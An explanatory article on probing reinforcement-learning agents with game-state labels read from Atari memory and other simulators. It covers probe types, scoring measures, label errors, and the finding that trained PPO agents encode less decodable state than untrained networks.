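# Simulator and game-state labels for probing reinforcement-learning agents

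## What is a simulator label, and how is an agent probed with it?

A simulator label is a value that a researcher takes from the program running a simulated world and attaches to one frame of that world. In a video game, the label might be the height of the ball, the room the player is in or the number of lives left. The game program keeps these values in memory to draw the next picture, so nobody has to estimate them. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict the label from the internal activity of a neural network, usually one that has learned to play the game. If the probe also predicts well on frames it wasn't trained on, the network's activity carries information about the quantity in a form that a simple formula can extract.

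In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers, which they called "probes", to the layers of image-recognition networks. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea back to two 2015 studies of word embeddings. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built a free simulator around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, so that a learning program could play its games. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) combined probes with this simulator by labelling the memory of 22 of the games.

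### The agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting and being rewarded. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

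$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight.

In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the computer moves the left one. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version, a player scores when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses points when it passes the player's own. The Arcade Learning Environment typically computes the reward as the change in score from one frame to the next. Its default observation is the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the joystick allows 18 actions.

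In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network implements the policy. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes a common design, the deep Q-network. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in the image and feed a fully connected layer. A final layer outputs the expected return for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

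For each observation, every unit in the network outputs a value called its activation. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the observation into a vector of activations, and the remaining layers turn that vector into an action. The probe takes this vector as input. The vector is often a few hundred numbers long (256 in the encoders that Anand and colleagues compared). The numbers have no names, and there may be no single number that represents the ball.

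### Game state and observation

The game state is the full set of values that the simulator uses to produce the next frame, whether or not they appear on screen. On the Atari 2600 nearly all of it sits in 128 bytes of working memory. Hausknecht and Stone treat those bytes as the complete state, while the save command of the Arcade Learning Environment also stores registers and address counters, so that a game can resume exactly where it stopped. An agent that plays from the screen has no access to any of this. (It can have: the Farama Foundation's documentation offers the 128 bytes as an alternative observation, next to the colour and greyscale images.)

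A single frame of Pong shows two paddles, two scores and a small block of pixels for the ball, while the game's memory stores the ball's vertical position as a number. The game program has to track this position itself because the console's video chip draws the picture line by line and has no register for a moving object's height, as SpiceWare (2019) explained in *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*, on a forum for Atari enthusiasts. If the stored value for this frame is 120, then 120 is the label. The encoder receives only pixels, so if its activations carry the ball's height, the network has extracted that information from the picture.

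A single Atari frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, and a player needs to know both. Agents therefore commonly receive the last four frames together, a practice known as frame stacking. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 games and could not identify any in which four frames left part of the state hidden. So for most Atari labels the information reaches the network, and a poor probe score needs an explanation other than missing input.

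The explanation usually lies in the form the information takes. A linear probe score measures how easily a linear model can use the information, so it can be low even where the information is present. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can never add information about the input to what it received from the layer before, yet linear probes in their image networks did better on the deeper layers. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person needs the photograph to recognize the lion in time to escape. Bellemare and colleagues found something similar with the console's memory. A learner given the raw 1,024 bits did not outperform learners given screen images, even though the bits were the state itself.

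### Fitting a probe

To test whether an agent's activations carry the height of the ball in Pong, a researcher goes through five steps.

1. Freeze the agent. Its weights stay fixed from here on, and no error signal from the probe flows back into them. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading and leave the network as it was.
2. Run the game and record. For each time step $i$, save the activation vector $h_i$ and the label $y_i$ from the same moment. With stacked frames, the label belongs to the latest one.
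3. Set some of the frames aside. Anand and colleagues fitted each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop fitting, and kept 10,000 for the test, with no duplicates between training and test frames.
4. Fit a linear map from $h_i$ to $y_i$ on the training frames.
5. Let the probe predict the labels of the held-out frames, and score the predictions.

In step 2, frames from the agent's own play (on-policy data) show how the network behaves in the situations it usually meets, but a good player meets only some of the situations the game allows. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes agents for the state of a small hidden automaton, warns that an on-policy score mixes how well the activations track the state with how much the agent confines the automaton to a few states. To address this, it adds a second probe on frames from random play. In step 3, it is safer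 to split the data by whole games. Neighbouring frames of Pong differ by a few pixels, so the training set may otherwise contain a frame nearly identical to a held-out one, even after exact duplicates are removed.

The linear map comes in two common kinds. A softmax probe treats every possible value of the label as a class of its own. Its formula gives the probability that the label has the value $k$:

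$$p(y = k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Each value $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$ and constant $b_k$. The probe multiplies the activations by the weights, adds the constant, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Fitting chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i)$, which is large when the probe gives the true value a low probability. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A byte can take 256 values, so with 256 activations as input, a single probe for the height of the ball has 65,792 adjustable numbers. Because that is enough to fit chance patterns in the training frames, only the held-out score counts.

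The alternative is to treat the label as a quantity and predict $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$ directly. A ridge regression probe chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting noise by balancing huge positive weights against huge negative ones. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula becomes ordinary least squares, which *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses on physical simulations, with one probe for each coordinate of the simulator's state.

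The probe is kept linear because a large enough network could learn to locate the ball from any activations that still contain the picture, so its success would reveal little about the agent. But a linear probe can miss information that is present in another form. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed one layer of a network on the game Breakout for the ball's horizontal position. The linear probe scored below zero, while a small neural network scored 0.91, close to perfect. "Linearly decodable" is therefore a narrow claim, and *When Does Reward Teach State?* defines recovering the state as linear recoverability "and nothing more".

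### Accuracy, F1 and R²

Accuracy is the share of held-out frames on which the probe predicts the right value. When one value is very common, a probe can get high accuracy by always guessing it. Anand and colleagues report the F1 score, which is calculated separately for each value and combines precision (the share of the probe's guesses of that value that are right) with recall (the share of that value's true occurrences that the probe finds).

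$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the ball's stored height is 120 in 2,000 held-out frames, and the probe predicts 120 in 2,500 frames and is correct in 1,800 of them. Precision is 0.72, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.80. For a label with many values, researchers average the F1 scores across values.

Regression probes need a different measure, since an exact hit is rare and a near miss is worth something. The usual one is R², the coefficient of determination:

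$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the probe's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error of always predicting the mean label $\bar{y}$. Suppose the ball's height is 60, 100, 140 and 180 in four frames, and the probe predicts 70, 95, 145 and 170. The squared errors add up to 250 and the squared distances from the mean of 120 add up to 8,000, so R² is about 0.97. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The score can also be negative, according to the reference page for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. A negative R² means that the probe is worse than always predicting the mean, which happens easily when it has fitted patterns in the training frames that don't recur in the held-out ones.

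Zhang ran nearly this experiment on Pong, with 10,000 frames, labels from the console's memory and ridge probes with $\alpha = 1.0$. In five rounds, each with a different fifth of the frames held out, probes on the best layers of two networks predicted the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 and 0.98. Both networks were world models, which learn to predict a game's future frames, so the result is about learned simulators and only indirectly about agents that play. Even an R² of 0.97 leaves a typical error of about a sixth of the label's standard deviation, or some 8 units in the four-frame example.

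Scores of different kinds can't be compared directly. If the label is 120, a guess of 121 counts as fully wrong for a softmax probe, just as a guess of 10 would, but it barely lowers a regression probe's score. A softmax probe's modest F1 and a regression probe's high R² can therefore come from equally informative activations. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* partly avoids this problem by reporting the average error in physical units, such as centimetres and degrees.

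### Why researchers use simulators

Outside simulators, labels for probing take a lot of work to produce. Someone has to mark the pedestrians in a street scene by hand, and two annotators may disagree about where one of them stands. Echchahed and Castro remark that access to the true state is not always a realistic assumption. A game program stores its state for every frame, so no one has to label it by hand. The stored height of the ball is exact because the program uses that number to draw the ball, though a researcher may misidentify the byte that holds it. The Arcade Learning Environment runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, so the emulator could produce the 50,000 frames behind one of Anand and colleagues' probes in under ten seconds.

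Researchers can also change the game's state, which they cannot do with recorded video. They can save a game of Pong, restore it as often as they like and let it continue with a different action each time. *OCAtari* (2023), a set of Atari environments that supply lists of the objects on screen, lets users create specific situations by writing to the console's memory. A researcher could use such a tool to move only the ball and see whether the agent's paddle follows.

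### What a score leaves open

Even if a probe for the ball's height in Pong scores well on held-out frames, its score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov gives an invented score of 87.8 as an example and asks whether it is high or low. To answer, we need to know what a probe would score by always guessing the most common value, or by using the activations of an untrained network.

The probe's score also doesn't show whether the agent uses the information the probe finds. The researcher fits the probe after the agent finishes training, and, as Belinkov stresses, the agent's own task plays no part in the fit. The activations may encode the ball's height even if no later layer uses it. In Pong, the agent could plausibly steer by the computer's paddle instead, since that paddle follows the ball.

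An agent may also use a quantity that is not part of its goal. A goal here is the outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. One Pong agent might use the ball's height to win points, another to keep the rally going as long as possible, and a third only to keep its paddle level with the ball. A probe could read the height equally well from all three.

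## How are labels read from an Atari game, and how accurate are they?

In the Pong example, the researcher already knew which of the console's 128 bytes holds the ball's height. The emulator supplies the bytes without names, and every game uses them differently, so someone has to work out what each byte means in each game.

### The annotated memory of 22 games

In March 2019 Ankesh Anand asked an Atari forum whether a list existed that matched memory locations to meanings, such as a character's horizontal position. A member called SpiceWare pointed him to disassemblies, which are cartridges' machine code translated back into readable instructions. Hobbyists have published many, but only some have comments explaining what each memory address is for. If a game has no commented disassembly, a researcher can make one with Stella, an Atari emulator with a debugger. Researchers play the game for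 a while so that Stella can separate code from picture data, save the disassembly, and rename an address such as "ram_8B" to "SquareX" once they work out from the code what it is for. SpiceWare warned that this takes a lot of work.

Anand and colleagues used commented disassemblies and kept the 22 games for which they could find and verify the important variables. Their Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI) consists of a list of named memory addresses and a wrapper, which is code around the game that looks up those addresses after every action. A training program works unchanged and receives a dictionary of labels along with the usual image and reward. In the example released with the code, the dictionary has 17 entries after one step of Ms. Pac-Man. The player is at (88, 98), the ghost Blinky is at (88, 50), and the count of dots eaten is 0.

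The paper sorts its 308 variables into these categories:

| Category | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 39 | horizontal or vertical position of any figure the player controls |
| Small objects | 27 | ball in Pong and Breakout, torpedo in Seaquest |
| Other positions | 124 | ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, ice floes in Frostbite |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 49 | remaining lives, oxygen meter in Seaquest |
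| Miscellaneous | 70 | bricks in Breakout, pins in Bowling, room number in Montezuma's Revenge |

(The counts add up to 309, because the paper prints a total of 41 for Asteroids where the entries sum to 42.)

Asteroids, Breakout and Berzerk account for 110 of the labels, while Pitfall, Q*bert and River Raid have five each. A low count can mean that a game has little to track. Pong's six labels cover the two paddles, the ball and the two scores. The seven labels for Space Invaders, however, cannot record which invaders are still alive. The game opens with 36 of them, and its only miscellaneous label is a single byte, which has eight bits. Pitfall has no label for the score or the clock, although both are always on the screen.

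### OCAtari's two readings of a frame

*OCAtari* describes the information in the console's memory as "only correlated (at best)" with what appears on the screen, because the game program processes stored values before it draws anything. The OCAtari environments therefore return objects instead of bytes. Each object has a category, such as Player or Ball, a position in pixels, a width and a height. The documentation page OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* also lists the object's previous position, its movement since the last frame and, in some games, the direction it faces. The library can use these values to compute the distance between two objects or whether they overlap.

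OCAtari finds objects in two ways. Vision extraction searches the image for each object's colours, which works because Atari games draw most objects in a few fixed colours. RAM extraction computes the same objects from memory, using formulas the developers wrote for each game. To find these formulas, they tracked the objects with the vision method during play and correlated every byte of RAM with every tracked coordinate. They also edited single bytes and watched what changed on the screen.

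Choosing a byte by correlation alone can give the wrong one. SpiceWare's disassembly of Warlords has one byte for the third player's horizontal position and another for a precalculated version, which the program uses when it places two players on the same line of the picture. Both bytes would correlate with the tracked position. Editing the bytes can help tell them apart, because a change to a copy disappears as soon as the program recalculates it.

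The usual measure of agreement between two such readings of a frame is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The same error lowers the score more for small objects. If one method places a ball 2 pixels wide and 4 high one pixel too far to the right, the boxes share 4 pixels out of 12 and the score is 0.33. The same error on a paddle 4 pixels wide and 16 high gives 0.60. High agreement would also be weaker evidence of accuracy than if the two methods were independent, because the developers used the vision method to find the memory formulas. If the colour search misses an object whenever the object crosses a background of the same colour, those frames are missing from the correlations too.

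*OCAtari* judges the 2019 annotations by this standard and concludes that raw memory positions are often not enough to describe the full state. Its example is Kangaroo, which is not among the 22 annotated games. The objection is therefore about the method, and each label has to be checked to see whether it applies.

### Errors between the byte and the picture

Anand and colleagues define their position labels as screen coordinates, but some of the labels cannot be screen coordinates. University of Stuttgart's *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge*, a programming notebook, prints the wrapper's output for one frame of that game. The player's vertical position is 235 and a skull's is 240, but the screen has only 210 rows. The game must apply an offset to these values, or count them from the bottom of the screen, before it draws the figures. Warlords counts from the bottom, since the first player's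 stored vertical position is 84 at the top of its range and 60 at the lower end.

A fixed offset or a flipped axis doesn't make a probe less accurate. If the row on the screen is $s = a y + c$, where $y$ is the stored value and $a$ and $c$ are constants, we can turn a regression probe for $y$ into one for $s$ with the same R² by rescaling its weights and shifting its constant. A softmax probe is unaffected by any change that keeps different values different. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the annotated label gives 2 lives and the emulator's own counter gives 3, presumably because the game stores only the spare lives, which is a fixed offset of one.

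Combining two labels can produce a wrong one even when each byte works well as a label on its own, because a game may draw objects at different offsets from their stored positions. Suppose a game stores the ball's vertical position as 120 and the paddle's as 125, counting from the top. If it draws the ball 10 rows below its stored position and the paddle exactly at its own, the ball appears in row 130, below the paddle. A label computed from the two bytes would wrongly place the ball above the paddle.

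Preprocessing also adds errors. Anand and colleagues warn that their labels are meant for full-size frames, whereas many agents receive an image shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Each row of the small image covers two and a half rows of the original, so heights of 120 and 121 may produce almost the same input to the network. With a softmax probe, confusing the two counts as an error. Another common step merges the last two frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, because some games draw certain objects only in every other frame. A fast ball can then appear in two places, although the memory holds only one position.

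Several quantities may also share one byte. In Warlords, the byte that controls the ball uses one bit for up or down, another for left or right, and the lower four bits for something SpiceWare had not deciphered. Read as a single number, the byte rises by 128 when the ball turns from up to down and by 64 when it turns from right to left, and the lower four bits add between 0 and 15. Extracting individual bits separates these quantities. The Python library plangym does this with the byte that records collected objects in Montezuma's Revenge, and can keep only the bits for keys.

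Breakout's bricks have the same problem. The wall has 108 bricks and the game has 31 miscellaneous labels, so most of these labels must cover several bricks at once. According to OCAtari's documentation, Breakout and Space Invaders use single bits to show or hide objects (in reverse order in Space Invaders). Suppose a byte covers eight bricks and a probe gets each brick right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all eight right in only 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of frames, so accuracy on the whole byte greatly understates how much information the network has about the bricks.

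Each byte of an Atari game's memory has to be interpreted individually, even if it is first split into bits. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) treats the memory as a grid of 128 by 8 bits to train a network that predicts the next memory state. As probe labels, however, separate bits can be misleading. When a ball's stored height goes from 127 to 128, all eight bits flip although the ball has moved by one step. *Learning Breakout From RAM*, a programming tutorial on CodeProject, repeats a warning from the paper by Bellemare and colleagues that game programmers often used the bits as parts of 4-bit or 8-bit words.

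In Kangaroo, a platform game, the program stores the kangaroo's height as one of several codes, which can make a regression probe fit poorly even when the network represents height perfectly. Suppose the codes for the bottom, middle and top floors are 8, 2 and 5, the three floors are equally common, and the network's activations contain the exact height as 1, 2 or 3. The best straight line from height to code predicts 6.5, 5 and 3.5. Its squared errors total 13.5, compared with 18 for always predicting the mean, so R² is 0.25. A softmax probe on the same activations would classify every frame correctly. Researchers therefore have to replace the codes with the heights they stand for before fitting a regression probe.

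### Values without an object, and objects without a value

In Venture, the player moves through rooms with different monsters. A reviewer of the paper by Anand and colleagues pointed out that the position labels for some monsters are meaningless in certain rooms, and asked how the benchmark should handle this. The byte behind such a label may keep its last value, so that the label describes a monster that is no longer there. Or the program may set the byte to zero, and a probe can then predict the label without locating anything. In the opening frame of Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the fruit's position is labeled (0, 0) before any fruit has appeared.

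A value can also be correct but describe something the agent cannot see. In Adventure, which is not one of the 22 annotated games, the screen shows one room at a time, but the program tracks objects in every room. Data Crystal's *RAM map* lists separate bytes for the room, horizontal position and vertical position of the sword, the bridge and each key. A probe may fail to find the sword's position because the sword is two rooms away and the agent has never seen it. An agent with a memory could in principle remember where it last saw the sword, so probing it for the sword's position would test its memory.

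Some things on the screen have no byte in working memory. None of the 17 labels for Ms. Pac-Man describes the maze walls. A maze doesn't change while the player is in it, so the program can draw it from the cartridge and save the scarce working memory for things that move. A researcher who wants a label like "there is a wall to the left" has to map each maze by hand or extract the map from the picture. Even a moving object can lack a stored position. SpiceWare mentions Combat, an early game that places its tanks at a known spot at the start and afterwards only has the video chip shift them left or right. No byte holds a tank's horizontal position, which is its starting position plus all the shifts since.

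### Beyond the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The same reviewer of Anand and colleagues' paper also objected that the labels for Montezuma's Revenge covered only the first room, although later rooms contain other enemies and items such as a torch and a sword. After the reply, the reviewer noted that a few games had more entries and raised the score from 4 to 6.

The released wrapper partly resolves the objection. The Stuttgart notebook's frame comes from room 15, at the bottom of the pyramid, and its 15 labels include the room number, the level, a code for the state of the room and the number of items the player carries. But the labels give positions only for the player, a skull and something named "key monster". No label is named for a torch, a sword or any other enemy. The wrapper covers the rooms that were missing, but it returns a position for the skull whether or not the room contains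 one, which is the same problem as in Venture.

A label is also of little use if its value never changes across the recorded frames. The reviewer doubted that a random player, or an agent trained for 10 million steps, would see enough of the harder games. The published version uses an agent trained for 50 million steps and reports its average game score, as the reviewer had asked. That score is zero in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns points for picking up the first key and cannot leave the first room without it, so the trained agent's frames almost certainly all come from that room and have the same room-number label. Veličković and colleagues similarly criticise random play because it may miss many relevant regions of a game. They recorded their own data with 32 different policies of Agent57, a pretrained Atari agent, to imitate human players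 of varying skill.

### Simulators whose source code is available

Much of this work is unnecessary when the researcher has the simulator's source code. A grid world, in which an agent moves from square to square, usually stores its map as an array with one entry per square. So does a typical implementation of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The label "there is a box at row 3, column 5" can be read from one entry of the array, which also records the walls. Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, takes a little more work because the researcher has to add code that exports the variables, but these have names and types. In a 3D engine, a script can request the coordinates of any object. Veličković and colleagues took the coordinates of ten bouncing balls from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, along with video rendered at 64 by 64 pixels.

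Such simulators avoid the problems of unidentified bytes, undeciphered bits and missing mazes. They may still use height codes and drawing offsets, but anyone can look these up in the code. Objects out of view are still a problem, and they are more common in 3D because one object can hide another. In 3D, an object at horizontal distance $X$ from the camera's axis and depth $Z$ also appears on the screen at a position proportional to $X/Z$. If the depth varies a lot, a network might encode the screen position perfectly and still score badly on a linear probe for $X$. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the label should be $X$ or the screen position.

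### Checks before probing

The first check on a label is to draw a cross at the labelled position and see whether it stays on the object over a few hundred frames. A constant gap means the label has an offset, and a cross that jumps while the object moves smoothly means the label is a code or a packed byte. It helps to include frames from several rooms or levels, and frames just after an object disappears. The check also catches misleading names. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the label "ghosts_count" is 3, but the dictionary gives positions for four ghosts. Three of them are at height 80 and the fourth is at height 50, so the label may count the ghosts still in their pen, or it may count from zero. Watching the label while a ghost leaves the pen would help show which is right.

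Next comes the spread of values. The reviewer asked for each variable's minimum, maximum and number of values, and a plain table of these will expose a label that never changes. Entropy puts the spread into one number:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of frames in which the label has the value $k$. A ball equally often at each of 150 heights has an entropy of 7.2 bits, and a brick that is intact in 90% of the frames has 0.47. Anand and colleagues drop every variable with an entropy below 0.6, which would exclude such a brick. The same cut can keep different labels in different recordings, because a skilled player destroys bricks that a random player never reaches. Two averages over "all labels" may then be averages over different sets.

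A label whose value is sometimes meaningless needs a mask, a second label that is 1 when the first applies and 0 when it does not. For a monster in Venture, the mask would depend on the room. The researcher fits and scores the probe only on frames where the mask is 1, and computes the baselines on the same frames. The object's presence can be a separate label with its own probe. If the fruit in Ms. Pac-Man is on screen in 10% of 10,000 test frames, only 1,000 frames remain for scoring the position probe, which makes the score less certain.

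Finally, the researcher has to compare the label with the other labels. In Ms. Pac-Man the score rises with every dot eaten, so a probe for the number of dots eaten may be detecting the score shown at the bottom of the screen. In the opening frame the player and all four ghosts have a horizontal position of 88, and such frames cannot distinguish a probe for one of them from a probe for another. A table of correlations finds pairs like these, as long as the values are quantities and not codes. A linear model that predicts the label from all the others, without using the agent's network, can detect a label that depends on several others at once. If that model reaches an R² of 0.95, nearly everything a probe finds could come from the other quantities. The researcher then needs frames in which the quantities change independently, such as those just after Ms. Pac-Man eats a ghost, which raises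 the score but not the number of dots eaten.

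## What did probes find in trained Atari agents?

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Anand and colleagues used labels for 22 games to measure how much of a game's state can be linearly decoded from an agent that has learned to play it. On average, the probes did worse on trained agents than on a network with random weights. The main part of the paper applied the same probes to encoders trained without reward, and those results are needed to judge the ones for agents.

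### The 2019 protocol

In each game, Anand and colleagues fitted a separate 256-way softmax probe for every variable that passed their entropy threshold. The encoders received one full-size greyscale frame at a time, so errors from shrinking the picture don't arise.

A game's score is an average over categories of labels, so in Breakout the ball's two coordinates count as much as all the miscellaneous labels together, most of which are for bricks.

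The frames came from either a player that pressed buttons at random or an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, limiting how far each round of updates can move the policy. The researchers made the trained agent take a random action in one step out of five to get more varied frames.

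### Encoders trained without reward

The paper compares several ways to train the same network without rewards or labels. A variational autoencoder compresses a frame into a short vector and reconstructs the frame from it. A pixel-prediction model generates the next frame. Contrastive methods learn to pick the true next frame from a set of candidates, without generating any frames. The paper introduces one of these, Spatiotemporal DeepInfoMax (ST-DIM). For comparison, it also probes an untrained network and a supervised one, in which the encoder and probe learn from the labels together. The supervised network's score estimates the best this architecture can reach.

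The mean F1 scores on frames from the random player were:

| Labels | Majority | Untrained | Pixel prediction | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Agent position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
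| Mean over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained network's mean of 0.44 is high for a network that has learned nothing, possibly because convolutional layers preserve much of a picture's layout even with random weights. The variational autoencoder averages only 0.40. On frames from the PPO agent, all the means are a little lower (0.38 for the untrained network, 0.62 for ST-DIM and 0.78 for the supervised network), but the methods rank in much the same order.

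Small objects such as balls and torpedoes are the hardest labels for every trained encoder. Methods that generate images have trouble with them because a ball of 2 by 4 pixels covers only 8 of the 33,600 pixels in a frame, so a model that leaves it out makes almost no error. Even the supervised network, which learns from the ball's exact coordinates, scores only 0.66.

ST-DIM does better because it compares small parts of the picture. From a frame $x_t$, the encoder $\phi$ produces one vector for the whole picture. From the next frame it also produces a vector $\phi_{m,n}$ for each patch, where $m$ and $n$ give the patch's location and each patch covers about a sixteenth of the picture. Training maximises

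$$\log \frac{\exp\left(\phi(x_t)^\top W \phi_{m,n}(x_{t+1})\right)}{\sum_{x^*} \exp\left(\phi(x_t)^\top W \phi_{m,n}(x^*)\right)}$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and the sum runs over the true next frame and other frames from the same batch. The expression is highest when the whole-picture vector matches the true next patch far better than it matches the same patch taken from other moments. The method maximises a similar expression for pairs of patches. If a patch contains little except the ball, the encoder has to represent the ball to find the match. Anand and colleagues add that this form of score, which is linear in each vector, pushes the encoder towards information that a linear model can extract. ST-DIM therefore has an advantage on linear probes that a method without such a score lacks.

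Without patches, an encoder can identify the next frame in Boxing from the on-screen countdown clock alone, because consecutive frames show nearly the same time and frames from other moments usually show a different one. A version of ST-DIM that compares only whole frames scored 0.81 on the clock but 0.13 and 0.14 on the player's horizontal and vertical position. Contrastive predictive coding, an older method, scored similarly, with 0.79 on the clock and 0.19 and 0.04 on the player's position. With patches, most of which don't contain the clock, ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and 0.56 and 0.37 on position. Pixel prediction did better on position, at 0.54 and 0.43, than on the clock, at 0.27, because the boxers fill much more of the screen than the digits.

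An encoder can meet its training objective by encoding one easy variable while losing the rest of the game state, even when the image shows all of it. Reward is a much narrower objective than predicting the next frame.

### Trained agents score below an untrained network

For the appendix, Anand and colleagues took the PPO agents they had trained on each game and probed their encoders. They probed the untrained network on the same frames. The agents averaged 0.27, the untrained network 0.38 and the majority baseline 0.11. The agent did worse than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, equalled it in Asteroids and beat it only in Tennis. Some of the results, with the agent's average game score:

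| Game | Game score | Majority | Untrained | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The Pong agent wins its games 21 to 0, but probes on its activations reach an average F1 of only 0.09. The average covers four categories of labels (the agent's paddle, the ball, the opponent's paddle and the scores). Because F1 cannot be negative, no category can be above about 0.38, including the position of the agent's own paddle.

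The agent's high probe score in Tennis is hard to explain. It is above even the 0.61 of the supervised network, which was meant to show the best case. Skill isn't the reason, because the agent loses by 4.3 points on average. Labels can be easier to predict when an agent keeps the game in a few familiar situations, but the untrained network reached only 0.25 on the same frames. The paper reports one number per game and no spread across training runs, so another Tennis agent might have scored quite differently.

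Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask for a thorough study of other policies and models. The length of training is also unclear, because they give it as 50 million frames in one place and 50 million time steps in another. Since each action is repeated for four frames, 50 million time steps would be four times as long.

### Why the agents might score so low

On frames from the same agents, the supervised network averages 0.78 and reaches 0.87 in Pong, so the frames contain the information and the network is large enough to extract it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* includes a similar check for its own agents, training each encoder on the true states to see what it can represent.

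A lack of reward accounts for part of the gap between the agents and the untrained network. The agent's average game score is zero in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, and negative in Private Eye. These four games produce more than half of the total difference. In the other 18, the agents still average less than the untrained network, 0.29 compared with 0.35, and the gap would be larger without Tennis.

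In Montezuma's Revenge, probes scored 0.68 on the untrained network but 0.07 on the trained agent, slightly below the majority baseline. A missing learning signal should have left the encoder, and so the score, roughly unchanged. Training must therefore have removed information that was there at the start.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and tracked the feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. The policy network's rank declined in five of the six games. In runs that collapsed completely, every unit in that layer output zero on every screen, so the network always gave the same action probabilities. A probe on such activations can do no better than guess the label's most common value.

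In Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, the collapse began in the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Moalla and colleagues kept the critic separate from the policy. The 2019 agents used one encoder for both, with separate linear layers for the policy and the value estimate, so a collapse that began with the value estimate could spread to the activations that the probe uses. This explanation fits Montezuma's Revenge well, but it remains a conjecture because Anand and colleagues did not report the rank of their agents' features.

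Complete collapse cannot explain Pong, where a network with constant activations would lose. The Pong agent may instead have discarded information it doesn't need. PPO changes the encoder only through the two linear layers, which output action probabilities and the expected return. The choice between up and down depends on whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle. If one unit encodes the difference between the two heights, its activation is the same for a ball at 120 with the paddle at 110 as for a ball at 80 with the paddle at 70. The agent moves correctly in both cases, but a probe on that unit cannot distinguish a ball height of 120 from one of 80. For such an agent, a derived label for the difference would work much better than the stored heights.

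Later experiments on Pong confirm that an agent can win with few active units in the layer before its decisions. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave PPO agents a frozen random encoder and trained only the layers after it. The first trained layer had 64 units, but only three were active in one agent that learned Pong. Linear probes on three units can recover at most three independent quantities, and Pong has six labels. According to the paper, some of this agent's units separate the actions and others encode the expected return, which they predict with an R² of 0.993.

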